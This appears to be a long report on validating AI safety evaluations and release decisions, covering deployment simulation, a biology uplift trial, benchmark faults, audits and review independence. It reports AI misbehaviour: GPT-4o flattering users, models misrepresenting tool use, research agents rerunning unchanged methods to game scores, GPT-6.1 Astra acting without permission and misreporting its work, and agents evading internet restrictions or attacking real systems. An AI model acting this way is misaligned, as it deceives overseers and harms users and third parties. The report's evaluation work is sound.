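*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's forecasts against ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The researchers took users' conversations with an older model, removed the model's last answer and had a newer model write a replacement. An AI judge counted how often the new answers fell into each of 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about using a tool. The same judge then graded real conversations with the newer model after its release. The study used about 1.3 million conversations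 from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

The study also checked the tests that OpenAI already used for launch decisions, which consist of prompts that had provoked bad answers before. These tests covered nine categories of forbidden content. In 13 cases, the real rate in a category changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The existing tests correctly predicted the direction of the change in 7 of these cases, and the replayed conversations did so in 12.

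Three of the existing tests' six misses concerned extremism. Every model had a perfect score on the extremism test, although the real rate ranged from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000 answers. Without those three cases, the existing tests were right in 7 of 10 cases and the replayed conversations in 9 of 10.

The sizes of the changes were harder to predict, as some of the results for GPT-5.4 show. The rates are per 100,000 answers.

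| Type of answer | Older model (GPT-5.2) in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |

For harassment, assuming no change would have been more accurate than OpenAI's forecast. Across all 20 categories, the forecasts were more accurate than that assumption in 11, but no more accurate on average. Among the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts were more accurate in 8. These larger changes matter most to a release decision, but nobody knows before release which categories will have them.

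According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was wrong by a factor of 21. It concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The simulation still gave the wrong rates, so most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, not from changes in what users asked. Engineers may be able to fix those differences, but until they do, a decision-maker can't tell which forecasts have large errors.

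The strength of this evidence also depends on when the researchers registered their forecasts. They registered the first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. Later they corrected two errors in the figures used for comparison. If the method were no better than the existing tests at estimating rates, an advantage as large as the one observed would occur by chance about 13% of the time with the March forecasts, 0.6% with the April ones and 4.7% after the corrections. Williams and colleagues say the 4.7% figure should not count as confirmation.

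The study's outcome measure also has limits. The same judge graded the forecast and the outcome, so both would miss any misbehaviour it can't detect. The study left out business customers, temporary chats and users who don't let OpenAI train on their data, and people planning serious misuse may prefer to use the model in those ways. It also counted bad answers rather than injuries, and Yu and colleagues point out that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm.

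Replaying conversations can still inform release decisions. Models mistook the replays for tests about as rarely as they did real conversations, and a search of the replays would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of the first model to do it. OpenAI says the method cannot measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, so it doesn't replace deliberate attacks on the safeguards. Outsiders can use a less accurate version based on public data. When Williams and colleagues replayed conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. These replays identified the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

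### Biology questions and laboratory work

For biological weapons, researchers can check whether a model that answers written biology questions well also helps a novice in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a randomised trial of this between June and August 2025 (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026).

The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. The study randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without their safety classifiers. Participants worked alone over 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that imitate the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

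Participants in the AI group could use o3, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, the models whose reports Reed and colleagues examined. Written tests had suggested that these models would help a lot, and Gemini had outscored human experts on several biology benchmarks. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core sequence of three tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so.

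So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a substantial effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from about 0.25 to 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Some results suggested that AI helped modestly. In the cell culture task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. More of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. An analysis designed after the trial combined all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

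One likely reason for the gap is that experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, whereas novices have to work out what to ask and notice when an answer is wrong. The models often gave the novices incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show how to do the physical steps.

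A developer that treats a high score on written questions as proof that novices could make a virus is therefore going beyond the evidence. Citing this trial to clear a model from late 2026 would also go beyond the evidence, because the trial used models from mid-2025 and its tasks left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case, since better tools or more practised users could change the result.

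Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, recommend that every trial state the people, tasks and settings its result applies to. They also recommend using the same model version throughout, because an update during a trial makes it harder to know what caused the result. Hong and colleagues gave participants GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through their trial. This kept participants' access closer to what a real novice would have had, but the result doesn't describe any single model.

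### The GPT-4o update that passed its checks

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which was then used by about 500 million people a week. The updated model flattered users, reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. By 27 April OpenAI had recognised the problem and changed the model's instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

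OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the standard tests generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy (this kind of flattery), although its staff had discussed the risk. The company gave more weight to the users than to the testers and launched the update.

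The user trial correctly predicted that people would like the update. But people often like flattery, and OpenAI needed to know whether the model was good for them. OpenAI had begun to train the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its user trials included ratings of the same kind among their measures. If training on ratings makes a model flatter people, the flattery will also raise its score in a trial that relies on ratings. A developer should therefore check a model with at least one measure not used in training.

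OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would treat problems such as deception and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the quantitative results are good. It planned an early testing phase for volunteers and promised to publish known limitations with each update.

Giving more weight to testers' unease would have prevented this false pass, but it could also produce false fails. The testers were right about GPT-4o, but one case doesn't show how often they are right. OpenAI could find out by recording the testers' verdict before every launch and comparing it with what users later experience.

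### Tests that were not isolated

Forecasts also go wrong when evaluators are mistaken about the test conditions. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. The evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the test environment online. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which ran the tests with it. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes a similar case involving OpenAI and Irregular, in which a target's invented name matched that of a real website and the model attacked the site.

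If a model attacks a real company after being told it is a practice target, that doesn't show it would do so knowingly. Its score is also in doubt, because a model with internet access might find help that the test was supposed to exclude. Evaluators can catch unintended internet access by trying to connect from inside the environment before each run, instead of relying on a description of the setup.

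Anthropic's first search for affected tests relied on another false assumption. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company searched about 141,000 records, believing these were all the records in which a model could have reached the internet. The company had missed a set of records in which models also had access, and in August it found a fourth break-in there, dating from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. SC Media argues that customers should ask whether an evaluator can identify every run that used a faulty configuration, even months later.

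### Why incident counts need a measure of exposure

Two of the organisations that Claude models had broken into did not know about the break-ins until Anthropic told them. If Anthropic had not searched, these break-ins might not have appeared in any count of incidents. Such counts include only what somebody notices and reports, and they depend heavily on how many people use a system.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument using driverless cars. Companies testing them in California had to report each *disengagement*, roughly a moment when the automated system stops driving. A company that tests on quiet roads will probably report fewer disengagements than one that tests in city traffic, even if its cars are worse. American federal crash reports have a related weakness. They count crashes but omit how far each company's cars drove,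 and a company with more cars on the road has more chances to crash.

The missing figure is *exposure*, the number of opportunities for a failure. Suppose the medical company receives 30 reports of unsafe medication advice from the old version of its assistant, which gave 3 million answers about medication, and 20 from the new version, which gave 1 million. The new version has fewer reports, but the rate has doubled from 1 to 2 per 100,000 answers. If the company also added a button for reporting bad advice, the rate might have risen only because patients find it easier to complain.

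Accounting for exposure is necessary for a fair comparison but not sufficient. A study of the driverless car company Waymo compared crashes over 7.14 million miles with estimates for human drivers. Lin and colleagues consider this stronger evidence than raw counts, but the comparison still depends on whether the human drivers faced similar roads and conditions. For misuse of an AI model, the number of conversations may be a poor measure of exposure, because most users never try to misuse it. The number of attempts at misuse would be better, but a developer can count only those it detects.

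Lin and colleagues discuss comparisons, but some claims don't need one. If a developer says its test environment cannot reach outside systems, a single break-in to one disproves the claim, however many runs there were.

### When monitoring should trigger renewed validation

Other industries use reports collected after release to correct earlier judgements. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes how the American reporting system for vaccines helped to reveal heart inflammation in some people after Covid-19 vaccination. Health authorities then issued a warning and adjusted the recommended dosage for males aged 12 to 17. Weidinger and colleagues want AI developers to correct their tests in the same way. For example, if monitoring shows that a model's code works but users often misunderstand it, the developer should start testing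 whether people can read the code.

A validation can go out of date even if the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more during the life of one ChatGPT model than between one model and the next. Changes to the model's instructions may explain part of this. A developer that repeats its validation only for new models would miss such changes.

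The developer should decide before launch what result will trigger a new validation. Suppose the medical company forecasts that 0.5% of medication answers will be unsafe, against its limit of 1.5%. Each month doctors check 1,000 randomly chosen answers given to patients who have agreed to this, so the company expects about five unsafe ones. It could set the trigger at 11 or more unsafe answers. If the true rate were still 0.5%, this would cause a false alarm in about 1.3% of months. If the rate had risen to 1.5%, the company would detect the rise in about 88% of months. If it instead waited until the measured rate exceeded the limit, which takes more than 15 unsafe answers, it would detect the same rise in only about 43% of months.

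A rising failure rate is only one reason to validate again. Monitoring can cast doubt on different parts of the original evidence, and a developer could plan its response to each.

| What monitoring finds | What is now in doubt | What to validate again |
|---|---|---|
| More failures than the trigger allows | The forecast | The whole release claim, using recent conversations |
| A kind of failure that no test covered | The list of risks | The release claim, with a new test for that failure |
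| New users, languages or tools | Whether the old result applies to them | The system under the new conditions |
| A false assumption about a test's conditions | Every result from that setup | Each release decision that relied on those results |

For catastrophic harms, where waiting for a completed incident would be too late, the developer can base the trigger on earlier signs, such as an attack that gets past one layer of protection before another stops it, or a user who obtains part of a dangerous procedure.

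## Fixing failures and faulty evaluations before relying on a new result

When a test or later monitoring finds a problem, developers usually change something and test again. Patricia Paskov, director of standards at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, described this cycle to NPR. A pass on the second try deserves more suspicion than a pass on the first, because by then the developer knows what scores well on the test.

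### Did the system fail, or the test?

If the medical assistant fails its test, the assistant may be unsafe, or the test may be faulty. For example, the doctors' answer key may contain an outdated dose limit. A company that wants to launch would rather find a fault in the test, and it probably can, since most large tests contain some bad questions.

Looking for grading errors only among the failures can wrongly turn a fail into a pass. Suppose the judge flags 12 of 1,000 answers as unsafe, and the company allows at most eight. Ten of the flags are false alarms, but the judge also missed ten unsafe answers. If the company rechecks only the flagged answers, it will count two unsafe answers and pass the assistant. If it rechecks all 1,000, it will count 12 and fail it. Reviewers should check a random sample of the passes as well as the failures, preferably without knowing which is which.

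When the assistant and the test are both at fault, the company should correct the test first and run the old assistant on the corrected version. Otherwise it can't tell how much of any improvement came from changes to the assistant.

### What the record should contain

The validation file needs an entry for each serious failure, with enough detail for a reviewer to see why the company thinks it has solved the problem.

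| Entry | The assistant failed a sound test | The test was faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | Unsafe advice about taking painkillers with blood thinners | Safe answers marked unsafe |
| Cause | Too few training examples about non-prescription drugs | An outdated dose limit in the answer key |
| Change | Extra training on drug interactions | A corrected key, with the old one kept on file |
| New test | Interaction questions that the training team has never seen | New answers, scored with the new key and separately by other doctors |
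| New faults | More refusals of harmless questions, or worse advice on other drugs | Unsafe answers that the old key caught and the new one misses |
| Remaining risk | Rare combinations that nobody has tested | Other outdated entries in the key |
| Earlier decisions | Versions already in use that may have the same fault | Every release that relied on the old key |
| Acceptance | Who accepted the fix, and who objected | Who accepted the new key, and who objected |

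The cause of a failure is the easiest entry to skip. A company that doesn't know why the assistant failed may block the phrase "blood thinner", which would stop the failures on the test questions but wouldn't help a patient who asks about warfarin by name.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that companies send a record of their corrections, with reasons, to an outside verifier and the body that oversees it. The verifier would then retest the system where people use it and look for regressions, which are new faults that the corrections caused.

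### Training against the test

A developer can make a system pass a test without making it much safer. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods that would correct faults in small language models. In one experiment the agents worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in a document or web page. They received scores from a single benchmark, on which their best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, the method closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, so on the second the trained model did worse than the original.

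The agents knew the benchmark's name and their own scores, but the researchers never showed them the questions. Secret questions are therefore not enough if a developer can submit one version after another and keep whatever raises the score.

The researchers repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams of agents, each working towards a different benchmark. Every team improved on its own benchmark, but the average change on the others was close to zero. Making the model refuse more was also an easy way to score well. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for methods that didn't.

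### How the study tested its fixes

In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues made it much harder to succeed this way. They chose ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and privacy violations, and gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 up to 48 hours to find a training method for each. Each method had to improve three to five benchmarks at once. The combined score was a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve.

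Each fault also had a hidden benchmark that the agents never saw or heard of. For all ten faults, the method with the best combined score also beat the original model on this benchmark. The researchers then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it was no longer an impartial test of the winner. They therefore tested the chosen methods with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and talks to the model being tested, and a judge scores the worst behaviour in the conversation. The chosen methods did better than the original model on almost every fault and length of conversation. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

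This is good evidence that the methods changed behaviour beyond the original tests. However, the models were small, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both questioner and judge, so a blind spot in it would affect the whole audit.

The check for side effects was weaker. A method failed only if the trained model did significantly worse on tests of knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. With 200 to 300 questions per test, the check could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten reported fixes, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, yet all ten passed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that ability is unchanged. A developer that needs more assurance should decide in advance how large a drop it would accept, then use enough questions to detect a drop of that size.

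In two longer runs on larger models, the researchers also checked whether candidates gave incoherent answers, refused harmless requests more often or were more aware of being tested. On a model with 32 billion parameters, the candidate with the highest safety score got 48.0 but was rejected because it refused too many harmless requests. Nearly all the other rejected candidates failed for the same reason. The best candidate to pass every check scored 21.6. The researchers would have chosen the 48.0 candidate if they had looked only at the safety score.

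In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and raised that model's Petri audit score to 65% in about 60 hours. The version Anthropic released scored 72%. The agent was optimising the Petri score itself, so the result is weaker evidence of how the model would do on a test that nobody had trained it for.

An earlier account on Anthropic's blog was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's title drops "Reliably" and adds "Well-characterized", which fits the evidence better because the method needs a fault that somebody already knows how to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that on research tasks where people can't easily check the work, automated researchers could produce convincing results with serious, unnoticed errors, which would leave a developer confident in a fix that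 hadn't worked. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether their improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, so a developer should run the final test after the last change to the model.

### Trying until something passes

Even without training against a test, a developer can pass by repeating it. Suppose an unsafe candidate has a 10% chance of passing by luck. If the developer makes eight independent attempts and stops when one succeeds, the chance of a false pass is:

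1 − (1 − 0.10)^8 ≈ 57%

The same calculation applies if the developer tests eight different unsafe versions once each and releases whichever passes. Real attempts are often not independent. A model that always gives the same wrong answer will keep failing the same question, so repeating an identical test may raise the chance of a pass by less than calculated. New questions, random variation in the answers and small changes to the model make the attempts more independent.

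Reporting only the successful attempt also makes a pass much weaker evidence of safety. Suppose half of all candidates are unsafe, and that on each independent attempt a safe candidate passes 90% of the time and an unsafe one 10%. A candidate that passes on its only attempt has a 90% chance of being safe. If the developer had up to eight attempts and reports only that the candidate passed, the chance falls to about 64%. If the developer discloses that the same candidate failed seven times before it passed, the odds are more than 500,000 to 1 that it is unsafe.

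The automated researchers also discovered this trick. Among 1,601 proposed methods, Chen and colleagues found 39 cases of cheating, and in 26 of them an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. One agent called it "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 reached the top three in its group, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

Honest searches have a milder version of the same problem, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. For each fault, the agents' best score was the highest of roughly 150. If 150 methods were equally good, the top-scoring one would on average score more than two and a half standard errors above its true value. Testing that method again on new questions removes this bias, as long as the developer reports the second score even if it is disappointing.

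A gate can limit the number of attempts or make each one harder to pass. If the medical company wants to allow eight attempts and keep its total chance of a false pass at 5%, each attempt can have only about a 0.64% chance of a false pass. If the prompts are independent and none produces an unsafe answer, that takes 335 new prompts per attempt, compared with 199 if only one attempt is allowed. The increase is small enough that a company that has fixed the problem can still realistically pass after its first attempts fail.

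The company also needs a rule for interrupted runs. If a server crashes halfway through, repeating the run is reasonable. But the company should define such technical faults beforehand and log every run, including abandoned ones. Otherwise, it may find technical faults mainly in the runs that went badly. Someone outside the team that trains the model should hold the unseen questions and replace them once the team has used the scores to make changes.

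### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. A different model was involved in an incident on 20 September, in which an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training.

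GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in that it was less likely to become "lazy" when a task got difficult. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems: "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off." A model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle may also keep going when it should stop and ask. If OpenAI trains a later version to ask more often, it should check both whether the model stays within its instructions and whether the laziness has returned.

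OpenAI held back a product it had planned to launch within weeks, so its release standard had some effect, but outsiders can't tell how strict that standard was. Jain said that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the original *Wall Street Journal* report did not identify them. If the standard was to be no worse than the predecessor, it may have been low. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes tests of that predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, by the UK's AI Security Institute. The model completed a simulated supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people install, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the attack was outside its assignment.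 OpenAI's usual safeguards were off during these tests, and the model may have identified the setting as a possible simulation.

At the end of September, Mint reported that OpenAI was concentrating on safety and alignment before releasing GPT-6.1 Astra or later models. A later release would be evidence of a successful fix only if OpenAI disclosed the two evaluations, both versions' scores and the limit it applied. Otherwise, nobody outside the company could tell whether OpenAI had improved the model or lowered its standard.

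### Popular benchmarks that turned out to be faulty

Developers have been more open about faults in tests of programming and mathematics. In 2024, OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, to replace an older, faulty version. A model solves a problem if its code passes hidden tests. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems before OpenAI chose the 500.

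By early 2026 progress on the benchmark had slowed, so OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. For instance, some hidden tests required a specific function name that the problem never mentioned.

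That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full set. If these problems can't be solved without knowing the answers, a model that hadn't seen the answers could score at most about 84%, and the best model had already reached 80.9%. OpenAI also found that every advanced model it checked could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, which suggests that the models had seen them in training. The faulty tests lowered scores and the leaked answers raised them, so a score of 80% was not a reliable measure of a model's ability to solve the problems.

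OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation after auditing the new benchmark too. In the audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, with a researcher making the final decision, and five engineers reviewed it separately. The agents and researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%).

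In a comment on *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent auditor who checked the whole set reported that 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. The auditor told the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

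The second OpenAI audit found a kind of fault that the first was unlikely to find. In 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers thought the main problem was that the hidden tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. The first audit, of SWE-bench Verified, covered only problems that a model often failed, and a model is more likely to pass a problem when its tests are too lenient.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, corrected its FrontierMath benchmark, which contains original problems that can take a mathematician hours or days. Experts had already checked the problems, but in May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch said it believed most of the flags but would release new scores only after people had finished checking. The corrected version, released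 on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Of the initial 350 problems, Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12, according to systems-analysis.ru.

Epoch also retested a selection of models on the new version. Scores rose, but the ranking of models stayed broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reproduces Epoch's posts. The errors would therefore have mattered little to someone using the benchmark to choose the best model. They matter much more to a release decision that uses a fixed threshold, because correcting them can move a model across the threshold without changing its rank.

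### What this means for safety tests

Errors that make a model look less able can cause a false pass in a test for dangerous abilities, though they are harmless to the public in most programming benchmarks. Suppose a developer must add safeguards when a model scores 50% on a biology test. If 15% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that would score 55% with a correct key will score about 47%, and the developer will release it without the safeguards.

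Developers also have less incentive to look for such errors in safety tests. OpenAI examined SWE-bench Verified after progress had slowed, when it had good reason to ask why its models kept failing. A developer whose model fails a test of weapons knowledge has less reason to ask, because the failure counts as evidence that the model is safe. Few outsiders can check these tests, because the questions may be too dangerous to publish. Public audits on the scale of these three are rare for safety tests, so nobody knows whether they contain fewer errors. Expert review before publication is little reassurance, since SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath contained errors despite it.

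A developer can at least give a private test to auditors with the necessary clearance and publish the number of faulty items without revealing the items. It can also run the test on a model known to have the dangerous ability, if one exists, or have human experts take it. If qualified virologists fail a question about virology, someone should find out why before treating a model's failure as reassuring. OpenAI notes that AI models now make this kind of checking much cheaper.

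When an audit finds errors, the developer should rescore earlier models, as Epoch did, and reopen any release decision that the corrected scores would change. Switching to a different test doesn't settle those decisions, and the new test needs its own validation. OpenAI replaced its coding benchmark twice because of faults, and both replacements turned out faulty.

### How often companies document a response

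Outside evaluators also find problems, and it is often hard to learn what happened next. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The reports covered March 2023 to August 2026 and contained 1,120 separate findings about advanced models. The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks.

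For the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk, the researchers looked for a public response from the company. A response counted only if the company described a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. They found no specific and proportionate response for 154 of the 179 (86%). Governments or other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but had taken binding action only once.

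Companies may have ignored fewer than 86% of the problems, because a company that quietly corrected a fault, or announced a new safeguard without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. Some fixes may be confidential for good reasons, since describing one can help attackers who still have access to an older model. But a customer or regulator who has to rely on the next version can't use an undocumented correction, and an evaluator can't retest it.

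Publishing the finding and the response together would help. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that detailed public reports let readers judge whether the developer's proposed actions address the concern, although such reports take more work and may reveal vulnerabilities. A company could publish the type of fault, the correction date and the retest result, and give the technical details only to the evaluator.

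### When an exception is defensible

A gate that never allows exceptions can leave people worse off. Suppose the medical assistant already in use gives unsafe answers to 3% of medication questions, perhaps because patients have started asking about new drugs. The upper bound on a replacement's rate of unsafe answers is 1.8%, above the 1.5% limit. Blocking the replacement would keep patients on the worse version. The company should first consider withdrawing the old assistant or sending medication questions to a pharmacist. If neither is practical, releasing the replacement under an exception is better than blocking it.

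An exception can also be reasonable when the test is at fault and a corrected one isn't ready, if other evidence supports the release. For instance, the company could show that pharmacists catch the assistant's typical mistakes, then launch only in clinics where a pharmacist checks every answer. A promise to monitor the system is weaker support, because monitoring finds harm after it has begun.

The company should record an exception before the launch and leave the failed result as it was. If it changed the threshold to 2% instead, the same release would pass, and later readers would never learn that anyone had made an exception. The record should name the person who accepted the risk and state which users the exception covers, what would end it and when it expires. A company that keeps renewing the exception has in practice adopted a looser limit and should defend that limit openly.

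An exception is easier to defend if the company can undo the release, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update, than if people can download the model. For a danger such as help with biological weapons, an unproven fix is a reason to keep the model restricted. The developer's wish to launch on time does not justify an exception in such a case, because the people who would bear the risk don't benefit from an on-time launch.

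## Who reviews the evidence, and how independent they are

When a company says it has fixed a failure or wants an exception, someone needs to check its account. Reviewers range from colleagues on other teams to government scientists. They differ in how much of the evidence they can see and what they can do if the evidence is inadequate.

| Reviewer | What they can usually see | What they can do | Main weakness |
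|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team separate from the developers | Almost everything | Challenge the evidence, and stop the launch if managers have given them that power | The company pays and promotes them |
| Contracted evaluator | The models and documents named in a contract | Run tests and report to the company | The company chooses them and may control what they publish |
| Embedded evaluator | Internal records, unreleased models and staff, within agreed limits | Check the company's evidence, run tests and publish, subject to redactions | They depend on the company's continued cooperation |
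| Government institute | Models that developers agree to share | Run tests, sometimes using classified knowledge, and advise | They can seldom demand access |
| Accredited auditor (a proposal) | Confidential records, in proportion to the assurance required | Give a formal opinion against a standard | Researchers are still working out the standard |

Companies often use several kinds of reviewer at once. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that American and British government institutes and three independent laboratories had helped it check key risks. Outside assessors received early versions of o3 and the final launch candidates.

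### Checking old evidence or running a new test

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, distinguishes between checking a company's own evidence and gathering new evidence in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). Suppose the medical assistant gives eight unsafe answers to 1,000 questions and passes. An outside team could check that evidence by repeating the test, looking for flaws in its design, or examining whether the result justifies the launch. The team could also gather new evidence by writing its own questions and looking for failures that the company never considered.

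A review of the design may find that the questions leave out herbal remedies, but it won't reveal a software error that appears only when somebody runs the test. Reviewers can expose both problems by asking the assistant new questions, but they need the company's records to find out whether seven earlier versions failed. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that reviewers with limited time repeat the tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.

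The tester's stated identity can also affect the result. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, kept the tasks the same but changed who the model was told it was talking to. The effects were small on average, but models answered supposed employees of AI laboratories more cautiously. Evaluators should therefore vary the identity they present to the model, as well as their questions.

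### Four levels of assurance

A company can describe almost any of this work as an "independent assessment", so customers need to know how much a particular review establishes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, auditors have more access to the company and accept fewer of its claims without checking them.

| Level | Access and scope | Confidence | Status in January 2026 |
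|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | Limited by what the company chooses to provide | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline for advanced AI |
| AAL-2 | More confidential information, and risks across the company | Less dependent on the company's statements | The proposed near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | A wider range of systems, decisions and risks, with fewer untested assumptions | Higher than AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
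| AAL-4 | The most extensive checks | High enough to rule out deception that would materially affect the findings | Not yet feasible |

Even at AAL-2, a company that deliberately hid an important record might not be caught. Brundage and colleagues want early trials of the two highest levels and research into how auditors could verify a company's claims without exposing its secrets.

An audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, so Brundage and colleagues recommend periodic in-depth reviews only for things that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions. They also recommend new reviews after major releases and serious incidents, and automatic monitoring of settings that change constantly.

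### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, which argue that the dangers of the company's models are acceptably low. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. It gave METR confidential material to check this claim. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support the claim. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version, and said it would update its review again if further changes affected its opinion (METR, 2026).

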